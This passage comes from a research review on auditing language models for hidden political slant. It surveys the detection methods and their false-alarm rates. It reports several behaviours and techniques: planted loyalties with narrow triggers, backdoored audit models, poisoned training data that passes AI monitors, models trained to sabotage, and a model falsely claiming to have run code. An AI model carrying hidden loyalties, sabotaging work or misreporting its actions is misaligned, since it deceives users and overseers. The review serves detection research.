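The sparse autoencoder revealed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Ordinary chat had almost never produced this lead, though two tools that don't use the model's internals did better than the autoencoder. The result may overstate how well all the tools work, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed them using twelve models that included this one.

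The agent also knew that every model had something to find. The success rates are therefore hard to apply to a real audit, where there may be nothing to find. The benchmark also has no clean models, so it can't be used to measure how often the agent raises a false alarm.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make models report their own training. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a single small set of extra weights that made each copy describe its behaviour. With these weights added to the AuditBench models, the agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method, but AuditBench reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the advantage may be small.

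They also tried the adapter on a replica of the model from Anthropic's 2025 exercise. With the adapter, the model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never the objective behind them. A political audit could likewise find odd patterns in answers about taxes and courts but miss that they all serve one party.

### Loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger planted a political loyalty in three Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them when this would benefit a particular politician, and otherwise behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met this condition and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't.

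Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models in five ways, giving the auditor more information at each stage. When the auditor didn't know the politician's name, the loyalty appeared in none of 1,350 responses, even when the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. Once the auditor had the name, the best method found the loyalty in 17% of responses from one model, and most methods found it less often or never. They didn't test any methods that use activations, but these might do better, since they point to earlier work in which simple linear probes detected models with hidden triggers.

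A narrow trigger is hard to find with random prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 contained it, an auditor would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Testing likely triggers could also take many conversations. With 100 politicians, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the auditor would need 100,000. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a range from loyalties with a narrow trigger to those where the model continuously judges whether to act. A broader loyalty should give auditors more chances to see it.

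An auditor that knows what to look for can also find it in a model that was never trained to be loyal. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor both the name and the condition, it elicited the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the loyal models. But it also elicited loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to be loyal. Testing other politicians' names helped distinguish loyalty from general compliance. In a simpler test of the 7-billion-parameter model, the behaviour appeared 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others.

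### Finding what changed between models

Comparing a model with its predecessor narrows the search, because most of what the two have in common drops out. The simplest method runs the same neutral passages through both versions and averages the difference in their activations:

*d* = average of (*h*(new) − *h*(old))

In the earlier two-number example, suppose a passage gives (2, 1) in the old version and (2.6, 1.8) in the new one. The difference, (0.6, 0.8), is exactly the political direction, and the political score rises from 2 to 3. If *d* looks like this over thousands of passages, the auditor can add it to the old version's activations and see whether the text becomes more conservative. In work by Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent used such differences to infer what a model had been fine-tuned on, much more accurately than by prompting. However, a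 changed score doesn't prove a changed stance, since the tuned Llama in Tam's study scored as Republican largely because of a constant and its formatting.

A crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models, can break the difference into themes. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used one to compare Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B:

1. They ran both models on the same web pages and chats and recorded 100 million matching pairs of activations from the middle layers.
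2. They trained a dictionary of 131,072 features with three compartments: one for Llama only, one for Qwen only and one for both. The features in a model's own compartment could not help to rebuild the other model's activations.
3. A language model described the features, and the researchers picked out those that looked concerning.
4. They steered each model along the chosen features to see whether its answers changed.

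Qwen's compartment contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning the feature up produced propaganda, and turning it down produced a more truthful answer. Llama's compartment contained a feature for American exceptionalism, and steering with it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. Neither feature had much effect in the other model.

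These are real political differences that no researcher planted, so they are more relevant to political slant than most audit results. Earlier work on censorship had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect ideological features, so the search wasn't fully blind. A compartment with 5% of the dictionary has about 6,550 features, and most of those they found don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The party feature appeared in all five training runs and the American one in four, while narrower features, such as one on Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three.

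Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble in early attempts to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is close to the comparison an auditor looking for hidden tuning would most want. Also, a feature found in only one model may come from pre-training instead of deliberate tuning.

Fine-tuning offers another way to compare models. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model with a hidden behaviour should learn to show it openly faster than a model without one. They train only a small share of the adjustable weights on examples of the suspected behaviour, then calculate

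recovered share = score after limited training / score after full training

In one test, training 5% of these weights recovered 64% of Qwen3.6-35B's known tendency to falsely claim it had run code, but neither of two behaviours the model wasn't known to have.

The method also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models, including the one opposed to AI regulation, from the original Qwen3-14B. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or even the exact behaviour. For the model opposed to regulation, Kane and colleagues used examples that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment of AI. But they chose models that already showed their behaviour fairly clearly, and the one loyal to Russia wasn't among them. They haven't tried the method in a realistic audit.

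A political version could train the old and new models on matched arguments for each party. If the new model learned one party's arguments faster than the old model did, but not the other's, that would be a reason to look further. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, so in principle outsiders could run this test without seeing the weights.

### Why screening the training data isn't enough

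An auditor with access to the training data could look for slanted examples before training. This works against crude attempts. In Lamerton and Roger's study, an AI monitor gave its highest concern rating to a few examples in each sample, and these always included some from the planted set, even when that set made up only about 3% of the data.

Subtler training data can pass automated screening. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted favourable attitudes toward Ronald Reagan, Stalin, Catholicism and the United Kingdom using short, ordinary-looking answers that didn't mention them. An AI filter given a full description of the method flagged at most 5.8% of the examples, and training on the rest usually still changed the model's preferences. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Claude wrote data that passed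 a monitor similar to Anthropic's own and still made a small model misaligned. Claude needed many attempts, and most of the successful data was fiction and role-play.

The effect of a dataset can also depend on the other data used in training. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on 5,000 lists of numbers from a German-speaking model, all addressed to one user name, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists addressed to other people, it answered in German 72% of the time when that name appeared. They suggest the contrast lets the model connect the behaviour with the name instead of the task. Testing each dataset separately would miss this, so auditors also need to test the model trained on the final mixture. Neither Clarke and colleagues nor Balcells Obeso and colleagues planted a party-political slant.

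### False alarms and the missing neutral baseline

When Draganov and colleagues asked the pro-Reagan model direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was, an AI judge flagged it as suspicious every time, but it also flagged the clean model in 30% of tests. If one model in ten had hidden tuning, an audit of 100 models with these error rates would flag all 10 tuned models and 27 of the other 90, so only about a quarter of the flagged models would have hidden tuning. Direct questioning did much worse on a model whose attitude depended on a trigger.

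*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better false-alarm record. A human working with an AI agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and two harmless models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

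When a behaviour has been planted in a model, the original model is the baseline, and everyone agrees on what changed. Political slant has no agreed baseline. If a new version moves ten points to the right of a left-leaning predecessor, critics may call this hidden tuning and the owner may call it a correction. Auditors can measure the shift and check whether the owner disclosed it, but they can't settle which version is neutral.

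Ordinary slant may also be harder to find than a planted quirk. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, while a leaning that develops throughout training could be more diffuse. These exercises involved only narrow political behaviours (opposition to one kind of law, or favour toward one country, person or religion), not a general lean to the left or right.

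Researchers could build that test from existing work. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on economic opinions, and its answers on crime and the environment shifted too, which is close to what a covert owner might want. Organisers could give auditors open models tuned in the same way to the left, to the right or on balanced answers, along with untouched copies, without telling them which is which or how many are tilted. Some models could show their tilt only in response to a trigger, and the organisers could steer some of the untouched copies at run time. The results would give detection and false-alarm rates for each level of access.
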